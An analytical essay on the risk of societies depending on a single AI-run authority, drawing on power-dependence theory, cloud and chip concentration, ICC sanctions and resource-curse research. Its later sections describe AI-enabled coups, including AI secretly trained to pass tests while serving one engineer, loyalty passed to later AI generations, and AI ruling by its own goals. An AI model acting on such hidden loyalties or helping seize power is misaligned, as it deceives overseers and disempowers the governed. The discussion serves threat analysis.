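# Dependence on a single digital authority: lock-in, concentrated power and the ability to leave

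## What a single digital authority would be

A digital authority is an AI system, or the people who command it, whose decisions on essential services and the use of force nobody else can override. No such authority exists today. AI policy researchers discuss the possibility, mostly under other names, because software already does much of the work that keeps a society running, and more capable AI might let one system take over all of it. People who objected to that system would have no other supplier to turn to, and the court that heard their complaint and the police who enforced its order would depend on the same system.

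### Ten towns on one system

An invented example helps to test the definition. Ten towns share a valley, and one AI system runs their power supply, payments, courts and police. It decides which streets lose power in a shortage, clears every payment, rules on disputes, and sends out the patrols, whose cars start only on its signal. If a baker in one of the towns receives a fine that she thinks is wrong, she can appeal, but the same system hears the appeal. If she refuses to pay, the money leaves her account anyway, and if she moves to the next town, she finds the same courts and the same bank. She and everyone else in the valley who does not command the system are *the governed*.

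A decision should count as open to override only if somebody can in fact reverse it, without the consent of whoever made it, and soon enough to help the people it affects. The towns' charter may well give the ten mayors the right to reverse any ruling, but that right has no practical effect if the fine stands whatever they order. A reversal that comes two years after the bakery has closed isn't much use either.

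An off switch is a harder case. Suppose the mayors have a working one, but the towns have no other way to keep the heating on or pay wages. The mayors can stop the whole system, but they can't cancel the baker's fine and keep everything else running. Whether they hold an override seems to depend on how long the valley could manage by hand. If it had six months of reserves, it could plausibly hold out and build something else, but two days of reserves would be too little. The definition sounds all-or-nothing, but in practice some cases will be unclear.

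### Who commands it

If the valley came under a single digital authority, the AI itself might rule, setting tariffs and court sentences according to its own goals, with nobody able to give it orders it has to follow. Or a few people might rule through it. For example, five directors could hold the passwords, and the system would carry out what they want in the courts and on the power grid.

The remaining possibility is easier to miss because it doesn't look like government. The towns keep their mayors, judges and police chiefs, and a company runs the system on a maintenance contract. Legally the company is a supplier, but nobody else can operate the system, and the police cannot leave the station without it. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, includes a fictional story that ends in a similar arrangement. A company called Apex AI holds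 three of the nine seats on an American government council for AI, and it also supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. By 2035 the executives of Apex and one other company could seize the council outright, but they don't need to. Their systems draft most of the proposals and their models evaluate the options, so the executives are in command even though the council keeps its title. 80,000 Hours presents the story as a stylised illustration, so it is evidence only that the arrangement is conceivable.

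Official titles don't matter if power is defined by results. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs adapt such a definition from the sociologist Max Weber. They define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, including when others resist. They also describe an actor that can dictate terms because its AI infrastructure has become indispensable to governments and industries, which is roughly the position of the maintenance company. Their main concept, "extreme AI-driven power concentration", is narrower than digital authority. It requires that a small group severely disempower a majority of people and that the result become structurally entrenched. The five directors in the valley might treat everybody well and hand the towns back next year, but they would still be a digital authority until then.

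Many indispensable suppliers are not rulers. If the company ran only the power grid, the police could still arrest its managers, and a judge could put somebody else in charge. The company becomes an authority only once the police, too, cannot act without its service. This is why the definition mentions force as well as essential services.

People can also lose control without anyone else gaining it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, where the outcome is not a foregone conclusion. On that definition, disruption alone can cause a loss of control. If the valley's system breaks down in January, the townspeople can no longer heat their homes or collect their wages, and no one gains anything by it. Such a breakdown shows how much the towns need the system, but not that anyone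 rules them.

### The singleton, a neighbouring idea

The best-known related concept, the "singleton", is older and broader. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, uses the term for a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency could, among other things, prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

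Bostrom uses "agency" very broadly. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. Even a moral code might qualify, if it were detailed enough to coordinate behaviour worldwide and its followers favoured one another so consistently that holdouts found it in their interest to join. But he is strict about reach, so a government of all the Earth would not count if independent space colonies lay within range of it.

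The two notions overlap, but neither contains the other. A moral code that everybody follows might be a singleton, but it involves no AI system and no one who commands one. A digital authority might cover a single country without being a singleton. Its neighbours could outgrow it or go to war with it, so it would lack the first of Bostrom's powers. Being able to threaten its existence would still not let them reverse a fine it imposed inside its borders. A digital authority might also cover a single sector, such as all the world's payments, and have the means to enforce its rulings there. If states still decided about land, schools and taxes, it would lack control over most of the major features of its domain.

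The difference in size matters a good deal to the people governed. People under a national authority may be able to cross a border, but Bostrom observes that emigration would not protect anyone from a bad singleton, because there would be nowhere outside it to go. After weighing the dangers of having a singleton against those of not having one, he thinks it more likely than not that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form one. He supports this conjecture mainly with a long historical trend towards larger political units and with technologies that might continue it.

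### Monopoly, world government, totalitarianism, extinction

A monopoly is the closest everyday comparison. In a valley with ordinary courts and police but only one electricity company, the baker could not switch supplier, but she could sue. If the company lost and still refused to reconnect her shop, the police would force it to. The company's customers depend on it completely for electricity, but a separate authority can still overrule it.

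An elected world parliament would govern everyone on Earth and would probably also be a singleton. But it would not be a digital authority if human judges could strike down its laws and human officials, rather than an AI system, had to carry out its orders.

A single digital authority need not be totalitarian, meaning that it need not try to direct the whole of life, including what people believe. Bostrom describes a superintelligent machine that the people living under it would hardly notice from day to day, because it only enforces certain background conditions such as security. If a machine like that were in charge of the valley, people could read, worship and marry as they pleased, the lights would stay on, and the fines would be mostly fair. It would still be a digital authority, because no one could overrule it if it began to behave differently.

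Human extinction sometimes appears in the same discussions, since an AI that escaped everyone's control might bring about either outcome. LessWrong's *Singleton*, an entry in the wiki of a forum on rationality and AI, notes that a singleton does not have to support a civilisation and might obliterate it on coming to power. No one would then be left to complain, refuse or leave, whereas under a digital authority people's ability to do these things matters for as long as the authority lasts. That could be a very long time if the authority locked itself in by closing off most of the other futures that had been likely.

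### AGI, alignment, exit and voice

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. The system in the valley could fall far short of AGI and still be an authority, because it only has to keep accounts, sort cases and dispatch patrols. Chin and colleagues similarly think people can lose control to AI far below the level of superintelligence.

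An AI is *aligned* if it reliably pursues the goals its designers or operators intend, whether or not those goals are good. For example, if the five directors want to ruin the baker, a system perfectly aligned with them will help them.

*Exit* means leaving an authority's reach, or withdrawing one's business, work or obedience from it. The baker exits if she moves beyond the mountains, and in a smaller way if she stops baking for the police canteen. *Voice* means trying to change the authority's conduct from within, by complaint, vote, protest or revolt. The two often mix, as when strikers withdraw their work and, usually, make demands.

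### How concentrated AI is in late 2026

Nobody today runs a country the way the system runs the valley, but the AI industry is concentrated, most heavily in chips and less so among model developers. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia had 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors.

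Among the companies that buy the chips, five American ones (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry. Epoch AI estimates that Google held the most. Stead and Hobbs put the share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google alone above two-thirds. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figure, because it would leave Meta and Oracle with less than five percentage points between them. Epoch AI's figure looks more reliable because it publishes its data and methods, though it too relies on company disclosures and analysts' estimates.

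Much of this capacity is for rent. Amazon had 26% of the cloud market in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, or 61% together, according to Synergy Research Group figures reported in TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). That market includes ordinary cloud computing, and AI services account for only about a third of it. The capacity is also concentrated geographically. According to an OECD report cited in ABC Color's *El gasto mundial en servicios en la nube crece un 55 %* (2026), the United States and China have most of the zones where cloud companies offer AI-capable computing, and emerging economies have 17%.

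No developer of the most advanced AI models clearly leads in computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much five of them used in December 2025, measured in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. The estimates are about 1.7 million for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta's laboratory and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so widely that either could have been ahead. Epoch AI estimates elsewhere that OpenAI used between 10% and 15% of the world's working supply and that the five together probably used less than half, but it warns that their share may grow much larger within a few years. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent the rest from cloud companies, some of which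 build competing models.

Customers have alternatives too. Bloomberg Opinion's *Anthropics IPO Dreams May Be Eclipsed By the Cloud* (2026) reports a September survey of 200 companies in which open-weight models accounted for more than a third of business use, up from 23% a year before. These models have published parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run them. The sample is small, and a company that runs an open-weight model on a rented server still depends on the server's owner. The field looks narrower when measured by income. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together from AI, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

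It is unclear where this will settle. In *Who Wins AI?*, Gahntz (2026) builds four scenarios from two unknowns: how interchangeable models become and how much capital it takes to build a competitive one. The leading laboratories collect the profits of an oligopoly only if models stay distinct and expensive to build. The suppliers of chips and computing power do well in all four scenarios. If a company grew into something like the valley's maintenance contractor, these scenarios suggest that it might well be one that owns data centres, regardless of who had built the most capable model.

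None of these companies is a digital authority, because a large market share does not give a company the power to override everyone else's decisions. The big cloud companies compete with one another, courts can give them orders, and they command no police. No company earns as much as 1% of world output, according to 80,000 Hours, and no institution, not even the most powerful government, makes all the important decisions. A digital authority over one country could be much smaller, and some governments already face few formal checks. But these governments rule through many separate systems and through people, and Stead and Hobbs point out that heads of state have always needed generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials who could turn against them.

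## When relying on a system gives it power

The company that maintains the valley's system may never need to threaten anybody. If the ten towns can't get electricity anywhere else, their mayors will hesitate to argue with the company about prices, and perhaps about other things. *Dependence* is the degree to which one party needs what another provides and cannot get it elsewhere. It can give a supplier power long before that supplier becomes a digital authority.

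### Power as the other side's dependence

In *Power-Dependence Relations*, the sociologist Richard Emerson (1962) defined power as a feature of a relationship rather than of a person: A's power over B is the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome. He argued that calling someone powerful means little without specifying over whom. The maintenance company, for example, might dictate terms to the mayors but have to accept those of its chip supplier. Because the definition concerns what A could do, the company has power over the mayors even in a year when it asks them for nothing.

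He then equated A's power with B's dependence on A:

P(A over B) = D(B on A)

B's dependence rises with how much B wants what A provides, and it falls with how easily B can get the same thing elsewhere. The price of the alternative also matters. A baker who could buy electricity from beyond the mountains at twenty times the price is nearly as dependent as one who couldn't buy it there at all. Emerson thought that only observation could settle how the two factors combine, so his theory predicts whether dependence will rise or fall, but not by how much. He mentions two experiments that fit the theory, in which people conformed more to a group when they had more invested in it and less when other groups accepted them. These results give the theory some support, but they come from small groups, whose circumstances are very different from those of a valley with one power supply.

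For the equation to hold, A must also be able to withhold what B needs. The towns depend on rain for their harvest, but nobody gains power from that because nobody can turn off the rain. Similarly, an electricity monopoly has much less power over a customer if courts can order it to reconnect her, however much she needs electricity.

Emerson distinguishes changes that reduce one party's dependence on another from changes that only make the dependence easier to bear. If the company imposed a curfew, the townspeople might come to believe that early nights are healthy. The curfew would bother them less, but the company could impose the next rule just as easily. To weaken the company's power, they would have to want less of what it sells, find another source, give it a reason to want something from them, or band together so that it has nobody else to deal with.

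### The cost that remains after adjusting

A cut-off can do serious harm in the first week but very little a year later. In *Power and interdependence*, the political scientists Keohane and Nye (2012) distinguish sensitivity from vulnerability. *Sensitivity* is the harm an outside change does before people adjust their policies, and *vulnerability* is the harm that remains after they adjust. In their example, two countries each import 35% of their oil. A price rise may hit both equally hard at first, but if only one can switch to domestic sources at moderate cost, the other is more vulnerable.

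They think vulnerability matters more for power, because a country that can adjust cheaply will do so, and threats against it will lose their force. They also warn against inferring vulnerability from import shares. The United States imported about 85% of its bauxite, the ore used to make aluminium, but nobody could call it vulnerable without knowing how much substitutes would cost and how long they would take to obtain. The same caution applies to market shares in chips and cloud computing, because some customers of a large cloud company could probably leave within a week, while others would need years.

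The time it takes to adjust can matter more than the cost. A low eventual cost doesn't help if adjusting takes a year and the food runs out in a week.

### How the valley lost its reserve

Suppose the ten towns need 40 units of power a day to survive. When they join the system, they keep their old power plants, which together could supply 50 units. The system is cheaper, so the towns buy all 40 units from it and leave the plants on standby. In the first year, the towns are sensitive to a cut-off but hardly vulnerable to one, because it would be unpleasant for only a day or so while engineers started the plants, and then the towns would have 10 units to spare.

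Ten years later, after no upkeep, the plants can supply only 15 units a day. The towns still buy 40 units a day, perhaps at the same price, so the change would not show in their bills. But if their supply were cut off now, they would be 25 units short every day until they had repaired the plants or built new ones. If capacity fell at a steady rate, it dropped below 40 units before the end of the third year, quite possibly without anyone noticing.

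The company became more powerful without doing anything hostile, such as sabotaging the towns' plants or forbidding repairs. It supplied electricity so reliably that the plants seemed pointless. In Emerson's terms, the towns needed electricity as much as ever but could get less of it elsewhere, which made them more dependent on the company and so gave it more power over them.

The towns acted reasonably. Suppose upkeep costs a town 1 million a year, a long blackout would cost it 50 million, and its mayor puts the chance of one at 1% a year because the system has never failed. On that estimate, the expected loss is half a million a year, so upkeep costs twice as much as it could save.

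One town's upkeep might make no difference anyway. If a sound plant supplies 5 units and a neglected one supplies 1.5 after ten years, the valley needs eight sound plants, since seven would supply only 39.5 units in total, which is too few. A town's own plant therefore matters only if exactly seven of the other nine towns maintain theirs. Otherwise the valley either falls short despite the town's upkeep or has enough without it. A mayor who expects the other towns to save money by neglecting their plants has good reason to do the same.

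But the mayors wrongly treat the chance of a cut-off as fixed. In the first year the company would gain little by threatening to disconnect the valley, but after ten years it could gain a great deal. Its spotless record from the years when the plants still worked is therefore poor evidence about later years. If the risk rose to 5%, the ten towns would expect to lose 25 million a year, and they could maintain eight plants for 8 million. Even then, no mayor would have a reason to start alone, so the towns would need an agreement to share the cost.

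A reserve needs skilled people as well as machines. Somebody has to know how to start the plants by hand, and after ten years the engineers who knew may have retired. Judges who have always let the system sort their cases might also struggle to do it themselves. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) lists the erosion of local and Indigenous knowledge among the harms that AI's spread may bring. The paper relies on a literature review and six interviews, so it can't establish how common such losses are.

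Chin and colleagues give the simpler example of a farmer who brings in a great harvest but cannot cook, and so stays hungry. They use the cybernetics term "requisite variety" for having enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way of a goal. By the end of the third year, the valley no longer had the requisite variety to survive a cut-off.

### Chokepoints

Large networks often become centralised without anyone planning it. Farrell and Newman (2019) argue in *Weaponised interdependence* that the networks that carry money, goods and information around the world tend to grow around a few hubs. A bank that wants to arrange transfers abroad joins the messaging service that other banks already use, which makes the service more useful to the next bank. Even a better rival then has to persuade many users to move at the same time. The businesses that built these hubs did so mostly for efficiency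 and market power, not to coerce anyone.

A government with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the *panopticon effect*. It can also limit or penalise other people's use of the hub, which they call the *chokepoint effect*. This is a strong form of pressure because hubs are efficient and hard to avoid. Power over people who depend on a company may therefore go to whichever government can give that company orders, rather than to the company itself.

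A government can use a company's central position in a network to cut off other states only if it has legal authority over the company and domestic institutions that allow it to give the order. Farrell and Newman found that the United States and its allies had both in financial messaging, provided they agreed with one another. On the internet, the United States could require companies to hand over information, but it lacked the institutions to make them cut off other states.

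Keohane and Nye had expected the world's networks to develop several hubs and become less lopsided over time. Farrell and Newman reply that hubs reinforce themselves, at least in the short to medium term. They exclude trade in ordinary commodities that have many suppliers and don't need a network. Their evidence is mainly two detailed histories, so it is more useful for explaining how a chokepoint works than for establishing how often governments could use one.

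### The International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court in The Hague, which tries people accused of genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity, has learned over the past two years how much it depends on American companies. In 2025, the Trump administration imposed sanctions on its prosecutor, Karim Khan. According to Cybernews' *US sanctions on the ICC strengthen the case for European tech sovereignty* (2026), Khan reported losing access to his professional Microsoft email account, and Microsoft denied the allegations. The court later replaced Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German product.

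It is unclear who ended that relationship. Cybernews reports that the court itself made the switch, but Aliyeva's *Microsoft ends cooperation with ICC* reports that Microsoft broke off cooperation and forced the court to look elsewhere. The second account comes from an interview that one defence lawyer, Gert-Jan Alexander Knops, gave to the Russian news agency TASS, and it needs better support before anyone relies on it. 1news.az's *Microsoft прекратила сотрудничество с МУС из-за санкций США* draws on the same interview and adds that the new services made work harder for lawyers in the court's proceedings. If so, the court was vulnerable as well as sensitive, because some of the disruption continued after it had adjusted.

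Individual judges had fewer ways to adjust. Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge under sanctions since 2025, lost her credit cards even though they were issued in the Netherlands and Canada. Her French colleague Nicolas Guillou cannot use any Visa or Mastercard, or order goods online if the sale involves an American intermediary. Having a European bank did little to help either judge because the card networks were American.

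*Больше никакой Америки. Международный уголовный суд полностью отказывается от ИТ-сервисов из США* (2026), from the Russian technology outlet CNews, reports that the International Criminal Court decided in September 2026 to give up every information system owned by a company under US jurisdiction. Ten days later, the outlet's *Америка бьет по Европе. ИТ-компании рвут связи с Международным уголовным судом* (2026) reported that ProcoliX, a Dutch provider of cloud services and secure email, had also dropped its contracts with the court, and attributed such departures to fear of American sanctions. A local supplier is a poor alternative if it is vulnerable to pressure from the same government.

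On 9 October the United States imposed sanctions on the court as a whole. The court has 180 days, until early April 2027, to address American concerns. Special licences permit many ordinary transactions until then, but if the court misses the deadline, American businesses and banks will no longer be allowed to deal with it. Benjamin Thorne, a scholar interviewed in *US sanctions* (Anderson, 2026), suggests that Washington may see the court as an "institutional pilot", in effect a trial run.

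The US government decided to impose sanctions, and the suppliers then had to decide how far to distance themselves from the court. The court could overrule neither decision. It paid salaries several months in advance, and it could also change its software and look for suppliers that would stay.

### Grain rations in Jharkhand

People can also lose access to something essential when nobody has a dispute with them. The government of Jharkhand, a state in eastern India, began to require fingerprint checks against Aadhaar, the national identity system, when households collected subsidised grain. The grain programme served about 15 million people. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2020) reports a trial that randomly assigned 132 subdistricts to introduce the checks early or late, so differences between the two groups could reasonably be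 attributed to the checks.

The checks alone did not reduce the theft of grain, and they made collecting rations slightly more costly for the average household. A little under a quarter of households had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card, and these received on average about 10% less than similar households elsewhere. When the state later used the electronic records to decide how much grain to send to the shops, theft fell sharply, but so did the benefits people received. The evidence on this later step is weaker because it relies more on comparisons over time.

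The state government made the rules in both phases. Households that the machine turned away could try again, link an Aadhaar number, or buy grain at the market price. Linking a number would presumably have ended the problem for many of them, so they may have been less vulnerable than they seemed in the first months. But families that need subsidised grain are the least able to wait or buy elsewhere, so even a clerical failure was serious.

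### A software company and its supplier

The stakes were lower and the alternatives better when OpenAI announced on 28 August 2026, in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, that it intends to end Cursor's access to its models. Cursor makes a tool that helps people write software, and SpaceX, its new owner, also develops AI. OpenAI proposed ending access on 12 November, about eleven weeks after the announcement.

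OpenAI made the decision, and Cursor's users cannot reverse it. But they can choose another developer's model or switch to another tool, so the change may annoy them without much long-term harm. If OpenAI were the only company with a capable model, the same announcement could put Cursor out of business.

### When the provider needs its users too

But dependence is usually mutual. The valley's company needs customers and would go bankrupt if it disconnected all of them. In Emerson's second equation, B's power over A equals A's dependence on B. He measures A's advantage as A's power over B minus B's power over A. If each needs the other equally, neither has an advantage.

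The balance of power depends a great deal on whether the users act together. If the ten towns pay equal fees and the company has no other customers, when one town leaves, the company loses a tenth of its income and the town loses its entire power supply. If all ten leave, the company loses all its income. Even if nothing changed in their own valley, the towns' position would weaken if the company won an equally large contract in the next one, because they would then provide only half of its income. Emerson illustrates this kind of shift with two children who have only each other to play with, until a third moves into the neighbourhood and befriends one of them. The child with two playmates slowly comes to dominate the other.

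The two sides must also be able to hold out for a similar length of time. If the company has cash for six months and the towns have reserves for two days, the towns will give in first, however much the company needs them in the long run. Keohane and Nye describe a less extreme case, the grain trade between the United States and the Soviet Union from 1972 to 1975. Soviet purchases drove up American prices, so both countries were sensitive to what the other did. But the United States clearly had the advantage, because it could store its grain, accept lower prices at home or give more food aid, while the main Soviet alternative was to slaughter livestock and eat less meat.

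The weaker side sometimes wins. Keohane and Nye point out that it may care more about the outcome, tolerate more suffering or be less divided, and they cite the American failure to coerce North Vietnam. Their comparison of dependence therefore gives only a first estimate of who has the better bargaining position.

The court in The Hague has around 900 employees, too few to give it much leverage over the American technology industry as a customer. Yet one of the licences that accompany the new sanctions covers email, web hosting and video conferencing. Peter Harrell, a visiting scholar at Georgetown University quoted by Cybernews, thinks it is meant to avoid giving Europeans more reasons to abandon American technology. Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold about 70% of Europe's cloud market, so they could lose a lot of business. If Harrell is right, the court is benefiting from the possibility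 that other European customers could leave.

Even a balanced relationship can leave some people unprotected. Emerson notes that two parties who depend on each other equally may each have a great deal of control over the other. And a balance between the company and the ten mayors wouldn't necessarily help the baker. The company needs the valley's fees, but losing hers would barely affect it, and the mayors may decide that her fine isn't worth a dispute.

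Users also have to be able to withhold what the provider needs from them. Customers of an ordinary electricity company can refuse to pay, but the valley's system can take the money itself. The townspeople could still refuse to work, but that would protect them only while those in command needed their labour.

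## How power gathers when the governed are no longer needed

The townspeople's remaining protection against the five directors who command the valley's system is that the directors need their work. The worry that AI could end that need rests on an argument with four steps:

1. Rulers have needed many people to work, fight and administer.
2. That need gave people leverage over their rulers.
3. AI could do the work instead.
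4. People would then lose their leverage.

*Leverage* here means what a ruler would lose if people stopped cooperating. If people lost this leverage, the result would probably be a *concentration of power*, in which a few actors can get their way without the cooperation of the rest.

Suppose the directors have an income of 100 million a year, of which 80 million comes from taxes on the townspeople's wages. The towns go on strike and demand that the directors refund 20 million in unfair fines. Three months of lost taxes would cost the directors as much as the refund, so they should pay if they expect the strike to last longer. Now suppose machines do most of the work, and taxes on wages bring in only 10 million of the 100. The strike would have to last two years to cost the directors 20 million, and the townspeople would run out of food long before then. The towns would lose this leverage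 even if the directors were no crueller than before and the towns' charter had not changed.

### How much rulers needed people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments serve people tolerably well largely because they can't function without them. States have relied on their citizens for labour, taxes and military service, and the paper cites the historical sociologist Charles Tilly for the view that this reliance made states more responsive. A government that wants skilled workers and a motivated army, for example, has reasons to build schools and extend political rights. Even a totalitarian government needs people to staff its security forces, and those people can refuse orders or stand aside while others overthrow it.

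Large projects have needed many people. 80,000 Hours notes that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and that Amazon needs 1.5 million to run. Anyone leading an effort that large has to persuade many people that it is good, or at least acceptable.

But people, like suppliers, have leverage only if they can withhold what the other side needs. Slave owners depended heavily on the people they enslaved, but took their labour by force. A regiment that refused to march was a much bigger problem for a ruler than a peasant who refused to plough, because the peasant was easy to replace or beat. So the second step of the argument is true of some people far more than others, and rulers probably had most to fear from those who carried weapons or held office.

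### How dictators lost power

The historical record fits this expectation. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik analysed the leaders of dictatorships from 1946 to 2008. Roughly two thirds (303 cases) lost power by non-constitutional means, which excludes natural deaths and regular procedures such as elections.

| How the leader lost power | Leaders | Share |
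|---|---|---|
| Coup by insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Coups removed a little under half of all the dictators who served, and two thirds of those who left office by non-constitutional means. People sometimes quote the second figure as if it applied to all dictators.

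Human insiders carry out every coup. Popular uprisings usually depend on insiders too, since a crowd rarely defeats an army that is willing to keep shooting. A leader who gives in to public pressure may do so because he doubts his troops would obey him. If all three kinds of exit need some insiders to defect or stand aside, then insiders were necessary in 267 of the 303 exits, or 88%. This is probably an upper limit, because some leaders may have given in to public pressure for other reasons. An assassin may be an insider, such as a bodyguard, or a stranger. Only foreign intervention, which accounts for one case in twenty, clearly doesn't require anyone inside the regime to turn against its leader.

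Coups have become less common. Lawfare's *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies* attributes this partly to the decline of military regimes, which made up 38% of autocracies between 1940 and 1990 but less than 10% when the essay appeared. Soldiers in such regimes use coups to remove leaders, almost as parliaments use votes of no confidence. For example, coups toppled two of the three leaders of Argentina's 1966–1973 dictatorship. Svolik's totals therefore describe the Cold War better than the present.

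A coup may also do little for the governed. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) recorded when autocratic regimes ended, rather than when individual leaders left, in countries with more than a million people between 1946 and 2010. They found that researchers who treat a change of leader as the end of a regime understate the stability of autocracies by about 50%. Insiders often replaced one dictator with another and kept the system that had served them. Their leverage limited what a ruler could do to them, but it protected everyone else only to the extent that the insiders cared about them or came from the same families and towns.

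### Oil as the nearest test

No government has ever run without people, so nobody can observe directly what happens when one stops needing them. The closest historical cases are *rentier states*, which get their income from oil or minerals and need comparatively little from their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues use them as an analogy. When a state doesn't tax its citizens, they take less part in politics, and the ruler can spend that income on keeping the elite and the army loyal.

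According to the political scientists Andersen and Ross, many studies have found that authoritarian countries with more oil are less likely to become democracies, which is the political version of the "resource curse". But oil may not be the cause. A dictatorship that scares off every other industry will depend on oil because it has nothing else to sell, and a country's earlier history might explain both its dictatorship and its lack of other industries.

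Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tried to address this problem in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Earlier studies had mostly compared different countries over fairly short periods. Haber and Menaldo assembled data from 1800 to 2006, followed each country over time, and found no systematic tendency for a country to become less democratic as its resource income grew. They had already reported in a 2008 draft that dependence on oil and minerals was not associated with the undermining of democracy or with less complete transitions to it.

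Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change*, using the same data. They accept that Haber and Menaldo may be right about the period before the 1970s, but they find a marked resource curse from about 1980. They argue that foreign companies took most of the profit from oil in developing countries until governments took control of it in the 1970s. A finding that appears only after a break in the data deserves some suspicion, but this break has a good historical reason. If Andersen and Ross are right, oil helps a dictator little until he receives the money from it, as we would expect from the leverage argument.

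In a review of the evidence, the economist van der Ploeg (2011) names Norway and Botswana as countries that became rich from resources without suffering the resource curse. David Wiens's *Natural Resources and Institutional Development* (2014) offers a possible explanation, based on a formal model of a leader's incentives. If institutions didn't limit the leader's discretion before the state came to rely on resource income, the leader has little reason to create such limits afterwards. Norway, for example, had a working parliament before it found oil. This suggests that a country would do better to constrain its rulers before AI supplies most of their income, but a model can't show that the constraints would hold.

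Oil states could do without most taxes, but they still needed soldiers, police and clerks. AI might replace these workers too, so the comparison with oil may understate the danger. It may also overstate the danger, because income from AI would at first go to companies, some of them foreign, rather than directly to the ruler. Most of the dispute over the resource curse is about whether autocracies become democratic. The evidence moderately supports the view that income from sources other than taxes helps a dictator resist demands for change. It gives much weaker support to the view that a healthy democracy would collapse once its government no longer needed its citizens' taxes.

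### Whether AI could do the work

80,000 Hours cites a survey in which leading AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could automate all human tasks by 2047, but a 50% chance that it could automate all human occupations only by 2116. Since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, the gap of almost seventy years suggests that the answers depended heavily on how the question was worded, so neither date deserves much confidence.

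*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the total amount of thinking done by AI is growing more than 500 times faster than the amount done by humans. The AI total may still be small, but it will overtake the human total if the trend lasts long enough. Whether it will last is disputed. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of gradual disempowerment for assuming that technological progress will continue without interruption. The estimate also covers only thinking, and a ruler needs people for physical work too, such as arresting suspects and repairing power lines.

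The leverage argument holds even without full automation, as long as AI can replace the people whose refusal would hurt the directors most. Once machines can patrol, for example, the directors can do without human patrols, even if jobs like cutting hair still need people.

Partial automation might even give some people more leverage. If AI could do everything in the valley except repair transformers, the forty technicians who could repair them could force the directors to negotiate within a week. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages rise during the early years of automation, then collapse before AI has taken over the last tasks. The model is an illustration rather than a forecast, but it suggests that workers might have the most bargaining power shortly before they lose nearly everything, when rising wages would make warnings sound foolish.

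### Seizing power with AI

A coup is hard partly because it takes so many people. Suppose a plot needs 100 officers, and each has a 2% chance of refusing and raising the alarm. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody raises the alarm is only about 13%. With five officers, it is about 90%. Real officers watch one another, so their decisions aren't independent, and a few battalions have sometimes taken over a country by persuading the rest of the army not to intervene. Even so, a plotter would nearly always prefer to need fewer people.

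*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, describes three ways AI could help someone stage a coup. One is that a leader might openly acquire AI that is loyal to him personally, meaning only that it reliably does what he wants. The valley's directors could, for instance, require every new patrol car to obey their office rather than the towns' charter. They might defend this as a way to avoid delays in an emergency. As the cars replaced officers, fewer people would be in a position to refuse an order. If the directors then ordered the arrest of the ten mayors, the cars would carry it out, and the few remaining officers would have to decide whether to fight the cars.

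The loyalty could also be hidden. An engineer at the company that built the system might train it to behave as the towns expect while secretly serving him. The towns would test it, find nothing wrong and put it into service. 80,000 Hours adds that such systems could pass their loyalty on to later generations of AI that they helped build, so the loyalty might reach the police or army years after the engineer's work. Outsiders with weaker AI would find it hard to detect. A hidden loyalty is therefore more dangerous to a careful government than an open one, because the government's tests may have convinced it that the system is safe.

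The remaining possibility is that one group keeps the most capable AI to itself. It would then have the equivalent of a large staff of strategists, hackers and weapons designers that nobody else could use. According to 80,000 Hours, companies already use some models without releasing them to the public. Exclusive access would matter most if AI began to do AI research and each generation sped up work on the next, because a small lead might then become a large one. A group with such a lead could perhaps hack an army's automated weapons without having built any of them.

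All of this is conjecture about systems that no army yet relies on. 80,000 Hours points out that mature democracies almost never have coups. It hopes that armies will be cautious and require safeguards before they hand weapons to AI, but fears that a war or an arms race could rush them. Controlling one government would still fall far short of controlling the world.

After the coup, the plotters would command the patrols, but if the valley still ran on human labour, they would need people to bake, teach and repair things. They could threaten these workers, but a general strike would still hurt them. A coup with automated forces would remove the insiders' leverage at once but leave workers with much of theirs, at least until machines could do their work too.

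### Drifting into it

People might also lose their leverage without a coup or a plot. Kulveit and colleagues call this *gradual disempowerment*. They argue that the economy, culture and the state each serve human interests partly because people make deliberate choices, such as voting and shopping, and partly because none of the three can run without human work. They think the reliance on human work may be more important, but it is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

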